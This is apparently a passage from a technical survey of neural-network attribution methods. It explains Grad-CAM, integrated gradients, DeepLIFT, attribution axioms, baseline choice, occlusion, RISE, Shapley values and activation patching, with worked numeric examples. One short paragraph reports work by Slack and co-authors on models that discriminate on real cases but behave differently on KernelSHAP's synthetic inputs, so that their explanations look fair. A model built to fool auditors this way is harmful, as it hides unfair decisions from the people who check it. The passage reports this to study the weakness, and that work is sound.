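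Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, avoids pixel-level noise by scoring regions. A convolutional layer produces several feature maps, each a grid of activations showing where one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each feature map Aₖ by its average gradient over all positions and keeps only the positive part of the sum:

wₖ = average over positions of ∂f/∂Aₖ, map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ).

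Suppose one feature map has a weight of 2 and activations of 3 on the left and 0 on the right. Another has a weight of −1 and activations of 0 and 4. The weighted sum is (6, −4), and setting the negative value to zero gives a final map of (6, 0), which software then enlarges to the size of the image. Users normally take the last convolutional layer. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) explains that people expect this layer to offer the best compromise between high-level meaning and spatial detail. Multiplying the map by guided backpropagation's scores restores the detail, but also brings back that method's failure to capture negative signals.

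### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with flat regions by following the gradient all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x. It averages the gradient along the straight line between them and multiplies by the change in the pixel:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

For the two-pixel function and a black baseline, the line runs through the images (α, α), whose total brightness is 2α. The gradient with respect to each pixel is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so it averages 0.5 and each pixel receives a score of 0.5. The scores sum to 1, the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. Because the calculation uses only the function's gradients, it gives the same result for networks A and B.

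Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Five points give 0.4 per pixel here, and 25 give 0.48. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total. They advise users to check this sum and add points if it is too far from the correct total.

They also used the method to find a design fault in a network that predicted whether a molecule would act on a given target. Several atoms had identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. The architecture did not fully combine the information about atoms and atom pairs, so atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds had to contribute equally.

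### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also uses a baseline but needs only one backward pass. An early version, in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), was meant to handle, among other things, the gates of recurrent networks, whose gradients can vanish. The method runs the network on both the baseline and the input and records how much every unit changes. Where backpropagation would use a ReLU's slope, DeepLIFT's rescale rule uses the ratio of the two changes,

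m = Δa / Δz,

where z is the unit's total and a its activation. Linear layers keep their weights. A pixel's score is its own change multiplied by the weights and ratios along each route to the output, added up over all routes.

In network A, changing the input from black to (1, 1) lowers the hidden unit's total from 1 to −1 and its activation from 1 to 0, so m = 0.5. Each pixel's score is 1 × (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. In network B, the first hidden unit's total and activation both rise from 0 to 2, so m = 1. The second unit's total rises from −1 to 1 and its activation from 0 to 1, so m = 0.5. Each pixel's score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as in network A.

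Both methods handle the minimum of two pixels poorly. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a black baseline, they attribute 1 to the first pixel and 0 to the second, as though the second did not matter. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added the RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative changes separately and gives each pixel 0.5. Shapley values, which average over the possible orders of adding the pixels, also give 0.5 each. Sundararajan and colleagues think that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

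A more serious problem is that integrated gradients can give very different scores for nearly identical images. It gives (1, 0) at (1, 1.01) and (0, 1) at (1.01, 1). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that with ReLU or maximum functions, the change in the scores can exceed any fixed multiple of the change in the image. Following the gradient along a path solves the problem of flat regions but doesn't make maps stable.

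It is also unclear how often flat regions matter in practice. Shrikumar and colleagues compared how well different maps identified the pixels to erase in order to turn one handwritten digit into another. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did best. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which the researchers take as a sign that saturation is uncommon on such data.

### Four axioms

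Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could separate a bad map from a badly behaved network, so they turned to axioms, properties that any attribution method should have. Four of them matter most here:

- Completeness: the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′).
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature has a non-zero score. (Sensitivity analysis, confusingly, lacks this property.)
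- Implementation invariance: functionally equivalent networks receive the same scores.
- Null player: a feature on which the function does not depend has a score of 0.

In the table, "no" means that the method violates the axiom for at least one network and input, not necessarily for most. For Grad-CAM, the features are regions of the image.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance | Null player |
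|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | no | yes | yes |
| Gradient times input | no | no | yes | yes |
| SmoothGrad | no | no | yes | yes |
| Guided backpropagation | no | no | no | no |
| Grad-CAM | no | no | no | no |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | yes | yes | no | no |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes |

DeepLIFT's agreement on networks A and B was luck. Sundararajan and colleagues pair network C with

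D(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)),

which computes the same function. At (3, 1) with a black baseline, the output is 1. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for C and (2, −1) for D, while integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. A network that subtracts D from C always outputs 0, yet DeepLIFT would give its pixels −0.5 and 0.5, so the null-player axiom fails as well.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the common claim that LRP lacks implementation invariance. LRP-0 is an exception in ReLU networks, where it is implementation invariant, as the gradient is.

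Completeness alone does not guarantee sensitivity. A method that always assigns the whole difference in output to the first pixel is complete, but it violates sensitivity when a change in only the second pixel caused that difference. Integrated gradients satisfies both. The factor xᵢ − xᵢ′ gives every unchanged pixel a score of 0, so if only one pixel changed, completeness requires that pixel to receive the whole difference.

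### The uniqueness argument

Sundararajan and colleagues went further and argued that the axioms lead to integrated gradients specifically. Their argument concerns path methods, which follow some path from the baseline to the input and add up each pixel's slope times its change in value along the way. Integrated gradients is the path method whose path is a straight line.

The argument first adds the axiom of linearity, which requires the scores for a weighted sum of networks to be the same weighted sum of the individual networks' scores. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, path methods are the only ones that satisfy linearity, completeness, implementation invariance and the null-player axiom, a result they take from a 2004 theorem by Friedman about dividing the cost of a project among its participants. The argument then adds symmetry, which requires equal scores for two pixels that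 play the same role in the function and have the same values. The straight line is the only path that never brightens one pixel ahead of another. For any other path, one can construct a symmetric function that changes only on the stretch where one pixel is ahead, and the two pixels' scores will differ.

Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the first step fails. The cost-sharing theorem assumes that larger demands never lower the total cost and that no participant's share is negative. Neural networks don't meet these conditions, because a brighter pixel can lower the output and scores can be negative. Dropping the conditions allows methods that the theorem excludes, such as those using paths that double back.

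For example, a path for the two-pixel function can start at black, brighten the first pixel to 1 and then the second, and then darken them to 0 in the same order, returning to black. The output rises by 1 when the first pixel brightens, stays at 1, and falls by 1 when the second darkens, so this loop contributes (1, −1). The path then follows the straight line from black to (1, 1), which adds (0.5, 0.5), for final scores of (1.5, −0.5). This path method satisfies the axioms of the first step, but it gives the second pixel a negative score even though brightening that pixel never lowers the output. No average of paths that only brighten pixels could produce that score.

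Lundstrom and colleagues fix the argument by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no pixel gets a negative score if moving any pixel from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the output. The only methods then left for smooth functions are averages over paths on which no pixel's value reverses direction. The result extends to ReLU networks under a technical condition on the paths.

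The repaired theorem still allows a family of methods. This family includes Shapley values because they average over paths that change one pixel at a time, and they also treat symmetric pixels equally. Sundararajan and colleagues had acknowledged this exception and preferred integrated gradients partly because it requires much less computation. Lundstrom and colleagues also cite a 2021 result by Lerma and Lucas that other single-path methods satisfy all the original axioms and are easy to construct, though they are less simple than a straight line. Later work has found further sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The case for the straight line therefore rests largely on its simplicity and the computation it saves, and none of the axioms determines the baseline.

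### Black birds and shifted pixels

A black baseline gives every black pixel a score of 0, because the factor xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero. Lundstrom and colleagues mention the problem this causes for a network that recognises a blackbird. In a minimal version, let x₁ be a pixel on the bird, x₂ a pixel of bright sky, and f = x₂ − x₁. The image (0, 1) has an output of 1. The scores are (0, 1) with a black baseline, which credits only the sky, and (1, 0) with a white baseline, which credits only the bird. Both baselines have an output of 0, so the usual advice to choose a baseline with an output near zero does not decide between them.

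Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested the effect of changing only how pixels are encoded. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. If a first-layer unit has weights w and the shift is m, changing the unit's bias from b to b − Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ cancels the shift exactly. The two networks have the same weights, outputs and gradients.

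The maps from the plain gradient and guided backpropagation stayed the same, but those from gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros changed. Integrated gradients gave the same map for both networks when the baseline was set to the darkest value in the data. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it was averaging. In the two-pixel example, the image (1, 1) becomes (0, 0) after the shift. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros then gives (0, 0) instead of (0.5, 0.5), because zeros now encode a white image, which is identical to the input.

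The darkest-value baseline also fails when the shift varies between pixels. Kindermans and colleagues added a faint drawing of a cat to every digit and again adjusted the first layer to cancel it. The maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients then included the cat in the explanation of the digit. PatternAttribution, which learns from the data how pixels vary with the output, was unaffected because adding a constant does not change that relationship. A person would notice the cat, but Kindermans and colleagues doubt that anyone would notice a similar distortion in a language or audio model.

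Integrated gradients avoids this failure if the user shifts the baseline together with the images, because the path then passes through the same pictures as before and the scores stay the same. The error comes from reusing the old baseline values, which encode a different picture after the shift. This mistake is easy to make because software often subtracts an average value from each pixel, after which zeros encode grey rather than black. Gradient times input and LRP-0 cannot be corrected in the same way because their formulas fix the baseline at zero.

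### Blurred, random and averaged baselines

Lundstrom and colleagues review several proposed replacements for the black image. One is to average the maps for a black and a white baseline, which gives the bird and the sky 0.5 each. Another is to use a blurred copy of the image. Blurring (0, 1) completely gives (0.5, 0.5), which also leads to scores of 0.5 each. But blurring doesn't change uniform areas, so their pixels score 0, just as black pixels do with a black baseline. For the uniform image (1, 1), both scores for the two-pixel function would be 0.

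Random noise is not biased towards any colour, but the scores from a single noisy image depend on the draw, so users would have to average over many draws. Erion and colleagues proposed averaging over training images instead, arguing that a plain black or white image is unlike anything in the training data. The scores then sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines. For example, if the baselines for the two-pixel function are (0, 0) and (1, 0), the first gives scores of (0.5, 0.5) and the second gives (0, 0), because its output is already 1. The average is (0.25, 0.25), which sums to 0.5. The map now depends on which images serve as baselines, and the comparison may be hard to put into words.

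### Whether any baseline is neutral

Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline to have an output near zero and to contain no signal. The second condition is needed because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero. Using that image as the baseline for an elephant would leave traces of the altered photograph in the map. For object recognition, they accept both a black image and random noise, but prefer black because it may give cleaner edges. For text, they use a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word but is a suitable baseline because training tends to shrink the vectors of unimportant words toward zero.

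More than one image can meet these conditions. In the blackbird example, every uniform grey image has an output of 0 and contains no object. A grey of brightness g gives the bird a score of g and the sky a score of 1 − g, so moving g from 0 to 1 shifts all the credit from the sky to the bird. A user who wanted the bird to stand out could choose a lighter grey and still meet both conditions.

Defenders reply that choosing a baseline means choosing a question. Shrikumar and colleagues tell users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Their own baselines for DNA are the background frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled copies of the sequence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise holds that maps with different baselines can all be valid, because each makes a different comparison. On this view, (0, 1) correctly explains why the bird's photograph scores higher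 than a black image, and (1, 0) why it scores higher than a white one.

The defence is convincing when the user has a comparison in mind, as a geneticist looking for binding sites does. It is weaker for ordinary photographs. Someone who wants to know which pixels made the network recognise a blackbird has not asked for a comparison with a black or white image, so the choice of baseline is left to the software's default. Naming the baseline beside the heatmap would at least tell readers which comparison it shows.

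## Intervention on the input: replacing pixels and measuring the effect

Path methods score a pixel by adding up slopes between the baseline and the image. A more direct way to measure a pixel's effect is to replace its value, run the network again and compare the two outputs. The measured effect depends on which other pixels remain, because pixels can carry overlapping information. It also depends on the replacement value, which is needed because the network requires a complete image.

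### The do-operator

Judea Pearl's theory of causality defines an intervention as a change to a causal model, which contains one equation for each variable that computes it from its causes. The do-operator, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. The resulting expected output, E[Y | do(X = x)], can differ from E[Y | X = x], the average output over cases in which X happened to equal x. For example, if X is a pixel brightened by glare, its neighbours usually have glare on them too. The average output over photographs with glare on that pixel therefore also reflects the neighbours, whereas overwriting only that pixel in the image file leaves them unchanged.

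The effect of an intervention is unusually easy to measure in a trained network, because a researcher can run the same image with and without a change and compute the exact difference in output. Doctors cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it, so they have to estimate the missing outcome from other patients. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) treats the network as a causal model, in which each unit's formula is an equation and the units below are its causes. Researchers can also set hidden units, as in activation patching. In network B at (1, 1), for example, setting the second hidden unit to 0 raises the output from 1 to 2.

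Replacing pixels measures their effect on the network's output, not causal relations in the photographed world. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes each real feature of an object from the number that a user feeds into the algorithm. The numbers cause the output, whatever the causal relations between the real features. For instance, a disease may cause the symptom from which a model predicts it. Changing the recorded symptom then changes the prediction without affecting the patient's disease.

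### Occlusion and leave-one-out

Occlusion is the oldest of these experiments on image networks. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus tested whether a classifier located the object or relied on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian pictured with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the most probable label became "tennis ball". On a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel, so a strong internal response was a poor guide to what the decision depended on.

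The leave-one-out effect of a feature is the output for the image minus the output after replacing only that feature with its baseline. For the function min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), blackening either pixel alone leaves the output at 1, so both effects are 0, and someone who tested the pixels one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. But blackening both, as an occluding square two pixels wide would do, lowers the output by 1.

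The opposite error occurs when the output depends on both pixels together. If a network computes min(x₁, x₂) and both pixels are 1, blackening either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. The two effects sum to 2, twice the original output.

### Searching for a mask

Software can search for the region that matters most instead of testing regions one at a time. A mask assigns each pixel a number m between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it. If the replacement is a constant μ, a pixel with value x becomes mx + (1 − m)μ. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) uses this formula and versions that add noise or blur the region. The search adjusts the mask to lower the class score while replacing as little of the image as possible.

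These two aims conflict, so the user has to choose how to weight them. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids that choice by fixing the area of the mask. The method finds the smooth mask that keeps the output highest for each area, then reports the smallest area at which the output reaches a chosen level.

Masks that preserve an output and masks that destroy it can look quite different. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that deletion generally gives sparser masks, because removing the evidence for a class takes fewer pixels than maintaining it. This fits min(x₁, x₂), where deleting one pixel is enough to destroy the output but preserving it takes both. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), however, one pixel is enough to preserve the output, and destroying it requires deleting both. Since either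 pixel preserves the output equally well, a search that returns only one solution leaves out an equally good alternative.

### Random masks

RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation, hides many random parts of the image at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define a pixel's score as the average output over all random masks M that keep it:

scoreᵢ = E[f(x ⊙ M) | Mᵢ = 1],

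where ⊙ denotes multiplication pixel by pixel. To estimate this, the software draws a small grid of zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by it. After thousands of repetitions, it averages the masks, weighting each by the output it produced. The coarse grid reduces the number of possible masks and avoids the erratic outputs that can result from switching individual pixels on and off. For a photograph of several sheep that a network had partly labelled "cow", the map pointed to the one black sheep.

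Only differences between RISE scores within a map are informative, because even a pixel that the network ignores can get a positive score. If each pixel of the two-pixel example stays with probability 0.5, the four masked images have outputs of 1, 1, 1 and 0. Every mask that keeps the first pixel gives 1, so that pixel scores 1, as does the second. A third pixel that the network ignored would score 0.75, the average output over all masks. RISE therefore violates the null-player axiom. Subtracting the average output over masks that remove the pixel would fix this, giving scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

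RISE is still used largely because it needs no access to gradients or hidden units. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it as a control for methods tied to one architecture, with 4,000 masks on an 8-by-8 grid. Its drawback is that each mask requires a forward pass. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), coarser versions can make the method practical for very large microscope images, and a variant for vision transformers drops tokens instead of pixels.

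### The average causal effect

Chattopadhyay and colleagues average over other images rather than over masks. Their average causal effect of setting pixel i to the value α is

ACE = E[f | do(xᵢ = α)] − baselineᵢ.

Computing the expectation directly would mean setting the pixel to α in many training images and averaging the outputs. The baseline is the average of this expectation over all values the pixel could take.

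Suppose the other pixel in the two-pixel example is equally likely to have any brightness from 0 to 1. The expectation is then 1/2 + α − α²/2, which is 1 for a white pixel and 5/6 on average over α. A white pixel has an effect of 1/6 and a black one an effect of −1/3. The white pixel's effect is now positive, whereas its leave-one-out effect was 0, because in most images the other pixel is too dim to bring the output to 1 by itself.

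By this definition, a white pixel in a given position has the same effect in every image. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider that an advantage. Their example is f(a, b) = ab with a baseline of (2, 2), where integrated gradients assigns a score of about 3.5 to a at (3, 5) and about 51 at (3, 100). They call this misleading because a and its baseline are the same in both cases. However, changing a from 3 back to 2 lowers the output by 5 in the first case and by 100 in the second, so the larger score reflects a real difference between the inputs. The average causal effect is better suited to describing how a network generally responds to a feature than to explaining one decision.

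Direct averaging is slow, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a second-order Taylor expansion around the average input, which needs only the means and covariances of the data. A further shortcut reduced the time per computation on handwritten digits from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds. But the expansion assumes smooth activation functions. In a network made only of ReLUs, the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the method returns the output for the average input. For the two-pixel function with α = 0.6, that gives 1 instead of 0.92.

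They also tested the method on a recurrent network that classified sequences whose labels depended on the first three entries. The third entry had an average causal effect of 0 but a positive score from integrated gradients. Replacing that entry with noise in a million sequences changed no predictions, so the network had never learned to use it. Both methods gave the second entry a positive score, although replacing it changed only nine predictions.

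### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing the winnings of a group among its members. For a network, let v(S) be the output when the pixels in the set S keep their values and the rest do not. With n pixels, the Shapley value of pixel i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out pixel i. The first factor is the share of all orders in which exactly the pixels in S come before i. A Shapley value is therefore an average of interventions, each of which adds the same pixel to a different set of others.

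In the two-pixel example with a black baseline, v is 0 for the empty set and 1 for every other set. The first pixel added raises the output by 1, and the second adds nothing. Each pixel is first in one of the two orders, so each Shapley value is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The leave-one-out effect of 0 is a pixel's contribution when it comes last. Shapley values average over interventions, but no single removal from this image changes the output by 0.5.

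The Shapley value is the only division of v(all pixels) − v(no pixels) that satisfies the symmetry, null-player and linearity axioms. Computing it exactly requires v for every set of pixels, and even 30 image patches have more than a billion subsets. Software such as KernelSHAP, part of the SHAP package, therefore samples only some of them. The axioms apply to a given v, so they don't determine how to fill in the missing pixels.

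### What replaces a removed pixel

Replacing pixels with a constant colour can add evidence as well as remove it. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas may look like a balloon to a classifier. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but good classifiers can often infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings, so blurring removes little information. Users may not know which colour their software inserts, because setting pixels to zero after preprocessing produces whatever colour zero represents at that stage, as *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) notes.

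A common alternative is to draw replacements from the data and average the outputs. There are two ways to do this:

- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The replacements X_rest come from the data as a whole, regardless of the pixels that remain.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The replacements come only from cases that match the remaining pixels.

If the left half of a face remains, the interventional version may fill in the right half with half a car, while the conditional version fills it in with plausible right halves of faces.

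Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined its values conditionally but used the interventional version as an approximation because it is much easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right definition. Setting some of the network's inputs by intervention does not change the distribution of its other inputs, so E[f | do(X_S = x_S)] equals the interventional v(S).

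Janzing and colleagues' main example has two features that are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and a network that returns the first, f = x₁. At (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above its average. The interventional Shapley values are (0.5, 0), while the conditional ones are (0.25, 0.25), because the second feature reveals the first. The conditional values give credit to a feature that the network ignores. Janzing and colleagues also report experiments with linear models in which the conditional values were further from the true attribution than the interventional ones. But they define the true attribution as the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the interventional Shapley value for a linear model, so the experiments could hardly have favoured the conditional values.

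A feature the model ignores can still matter to an auditor, since a lender may drop a protected attribute from its model but keep a close proxy for it. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that conditional Shapley values can reveal such indirect influence, whereas interventional ones always give a feature 0 if changing it alone never affects the output.

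### Off-manifold inputs

The main objection to independent replacement is that it creates off-manifold inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, where the third is always the product of the first two. Interventional replacement could turn a real case such as (2, 3, 6) into (2, 3, −1), which can't occur. The model was not trained on such cases, but its output for them still affects the explanation of the real one. Covering part of a photograph with a grey square creates the same problem.

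The problem also makes deception possible. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and co-authors, who built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so the resulting explanations looked fair. A defender of interventional values can correctly point out that the network does produce those outputs, but they matter little to a user who wants to know about decisions on real applicants.

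Conditional values avoid impossible cases, but they require a model of how the features depend on one another for every subset of features, and errors in that model carry over to the scores. The scores also depend on which features are included. Suppose the pixels of min(1, x₁ + x₂) are independent and each is black or white with equal probability. At (1, 1), the output is 0.25 above average, and each pixel has a conditional Shapley value of 0.125. If the image also contains a third pixel that always matches the second, all three receive 0.083. The first pixel loses a third of its score because the second was duplicated. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two kinds of value a catch-22.

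### The glare pixel

The earlier example of a suppressor variable, the glare pixel, shows how far the two kinds of value can diverge. Let the label y and the glare, now written d, be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. As before,

x₁ = y + d,  x₂ = d,  f = x₁ − x₂ = y.

For example, an image with y = 1 and d = 2 has pixels (3, 2) and output 1. Computing the Shapley values requires v for four sets of pixels.

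| Pixels that remain | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 3 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 1.5 |
| x₂ = 2 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional column, the missing pixel takes its overall average of 0, since only the average matters for a linear function. In the conditional column, the entry for x₁ is the expected value of y given that y + d = 3. Since y and d vary equally, each contributes 1.5 on average. The entry for x₂ stays at 0 because knowing the glare gives no information about y.

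Averaging over the two orders gives the interventional values

φ₁ = ½[(3 − 0) + (1 − (−2))] = 3
φ₂ = ½[(−2 − 0) + (1 − 3)] = −2

and the conditional values

φ₁ = ½[(1.5 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1.25
φ₂ = ½[(0 − 0) + (1 − 1.5)] = −0.25.

Both pairs sum to 1. The interventional pair measures the average change in the network's output when someone sets a pixel to its observed value without affecting the other pixel. The glare pixel's value in this pair is large and negative because the network subtracts that pixel. The conditional pair measures how learning a pixel's value changes the best prediction of the output. Learning the glare pixel's value helps only after the first pixel is known, when it corrects the prediction from 1.5 to 1.

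Neither pair gives the glare pixel the 0 that Kindermans and colleagues would want, so switching to conditional values reduces the suppressor's score without eliminating it. The interventional average for x₁ = 3 also includes off-manifold images such as (3, −2), which would require a label of 5, five standard deviations from the mean. These images cause no problem here because a linear function follows the same formula everywhere, but a deep network may behave differently off the manifold.

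### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) recommends choosing between interventional and conditional values by purpose. Interventional values are true to the model, so they suit a loan applicant who wants to know why a bank's model refused the loan. A biologist who cares about genes, and not about any particular model of them, needs conditional values, which are true to the data.

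For the first case, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loan records to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. They explain that this follows mathematically, because in a linear model the interventional value is exactly the effect of setting a feature to its average. Applicants can learn from this result which entries on the form to change, but not whether they could change one of those facts about themselves without affecting others.

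The second case used gene activity from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. But interventional values did about as well when Chen and colleagues switched to elastic net, a type of regression that spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours, so training a different model may be the better solution for a scientist.

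### Features that cause one another

Conditional values reflect correlations between features, whatever their cause. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) instead apply the do-operator to the real features, so that intervening on one feature also changes the features it causes. They object that Janzing and colleagues leave out the causal relations between real features and so get values that ignore root causes.

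Heskes and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. If each degree adds 10 rentals and the average temperature is 15 degrees over the year and 5 in winter, the prediction for a winter day at 13 degrees is 20 below average. Interventional values attribute all −20 to the temperature, as they would on an autumn day at 13 degrees. Causal Shapley values give the season −50 and the temperature +30, which reflects that the day was warm for winter. An asymmetric version, which always places causes before their effects, gives −100 and +80. Heskes and colleagues say the choice between these two versions depends on the context.

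The suppressor example changes in the same way if x₂ is the age and x₁ the blood pressure from Haufe and colleagues' medical example, each measured from its average. In the terms of *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023), setting the age to 2 has a direct effect of −2 on the output and an indirect effect of 2 through the blood pressure, for a total of 0. In the interventional column of the table, only one entry changes, from −2 to 0, and the causal Shapley values are (2, −1). If age always comes first, the values are (1, 0), the scores that Kindermans and colleagues prefer.

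For photographs, causal values rarely differ from interventional ones. Neighbouring pixels are similar because the same lamp or object affects them all, so changing one pixel leaves the others as they were. For features such as age and blood pressure, someone has to supply the causal relations, since the network's weights don't contain them.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, interventional and conditional values agree only when the features are independent. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest rewriting a model in terms of independent factors. In the glare example, these factors are y and d, which score 1 and 0 under either definition. But recovering such factors from the pixels of a real photograph is hard.

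Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, give a single score to features that interact, either in the model or in the data. For f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with independent features that average 0, the Shapley values are (1, 1, 1), although setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output by 2 and setting x₁ to 0 lowers it by 1. Their method gives x₁ a score of 1 and gives x₂ and x₃ a joint score of 2. With conditional values, it would also group the two pixels in the glare example and give them a joint score of 1. Grouping avoids dividing the credit, but the joint score no longer shows that the network subtracts one pixel from the other.

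## Intervention inside the network: replacing activations

Replacing pixels cannot show how networks A and B differ, because the two give the same output for every image. To find out how a network computes its output, researchers overwrite the activation of a hidden unit during the forward pass, let the later layers run as usual and record how the output changes. This is a central method of mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into algorithms people can understand.

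### Ablation and activation patching

Zero ablation sets an activation to 0. At the input (1, 1), network A's only hidden unit is already at 0, so ablating it changes nothing. In network B, the first hidden unit is at 2, and ablating it lowers the output from 1 to −1.

However, zero is an arbitrary replacement value. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out that later units may rely on a unit's average activation as if it were a bias, and they found zero ablation noisy in practice. They used mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes the information that varies between those inputs and keeps what they have in common.

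Activation patching replaces a unit's value with the value it takes on one specific other input. Let (1, 1) be the clean input and the black image (0, 0) the corrupted one. For the black image, network A's hidden unit is 1. Inserting that value lowers the output from 1 to 0, so this unit accounts for the entire difference in output between the two images, even though zero ablation had no effect. In network B, patching the first hidden unit changes the output by −2 and patching the second changes it by +1.

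For a component n with activation n(x) on the input x, the patching effect is

c(n) = E[L(x | do(n ← n(x′))) − L(x)],

where x′ supplies the replacement and the average runs over pairs of inputs. L is the measure of the output, often the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. The do-operator has the same meaning as for pixels, but it now overwrites an internal variable.

### A landmark and its city

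Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one layer's output with the saved one. Suppose the logit of "Rome" is 4 above that of "Paris" for the Colosseum prompt and 4 below it for the Louvre prompt. If the difference in the patched run is 1, patching has changed it by −3, which is three eighths of the full change of −8 between the two prompts. Repeating this for every layer shows where the model processes the landmark.

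The choice of the other prompt determines which components the experiment can find. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate the components that process the language, and using a pair of prompts that ask for the city and the country would locate those that select the attribute. The experiment can't find components that respond to both prompts in the same way, such as any that signal that a place name should come next, because replacing their activations has no effect.

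The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Noising inserts corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether a component is necessary to maintain the answer. Denoising inserts clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore it. If a later component needs signals from both A and B, as min(x₁, x₂) needs both pixels, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If one signal is enough, as in min(1, x₁ + x₂), noising only one has no effect, and denoising either one restores the answer. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts patching for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere, which would be wrong when the output needs both signals.

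### Following a path

A patch normally affects every later component, so it mixes a component's direct effect with its effects through other components. Path patching changes the activation only along chosen connections. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents the method as a general way to state and test claims about where a behaviour is located.

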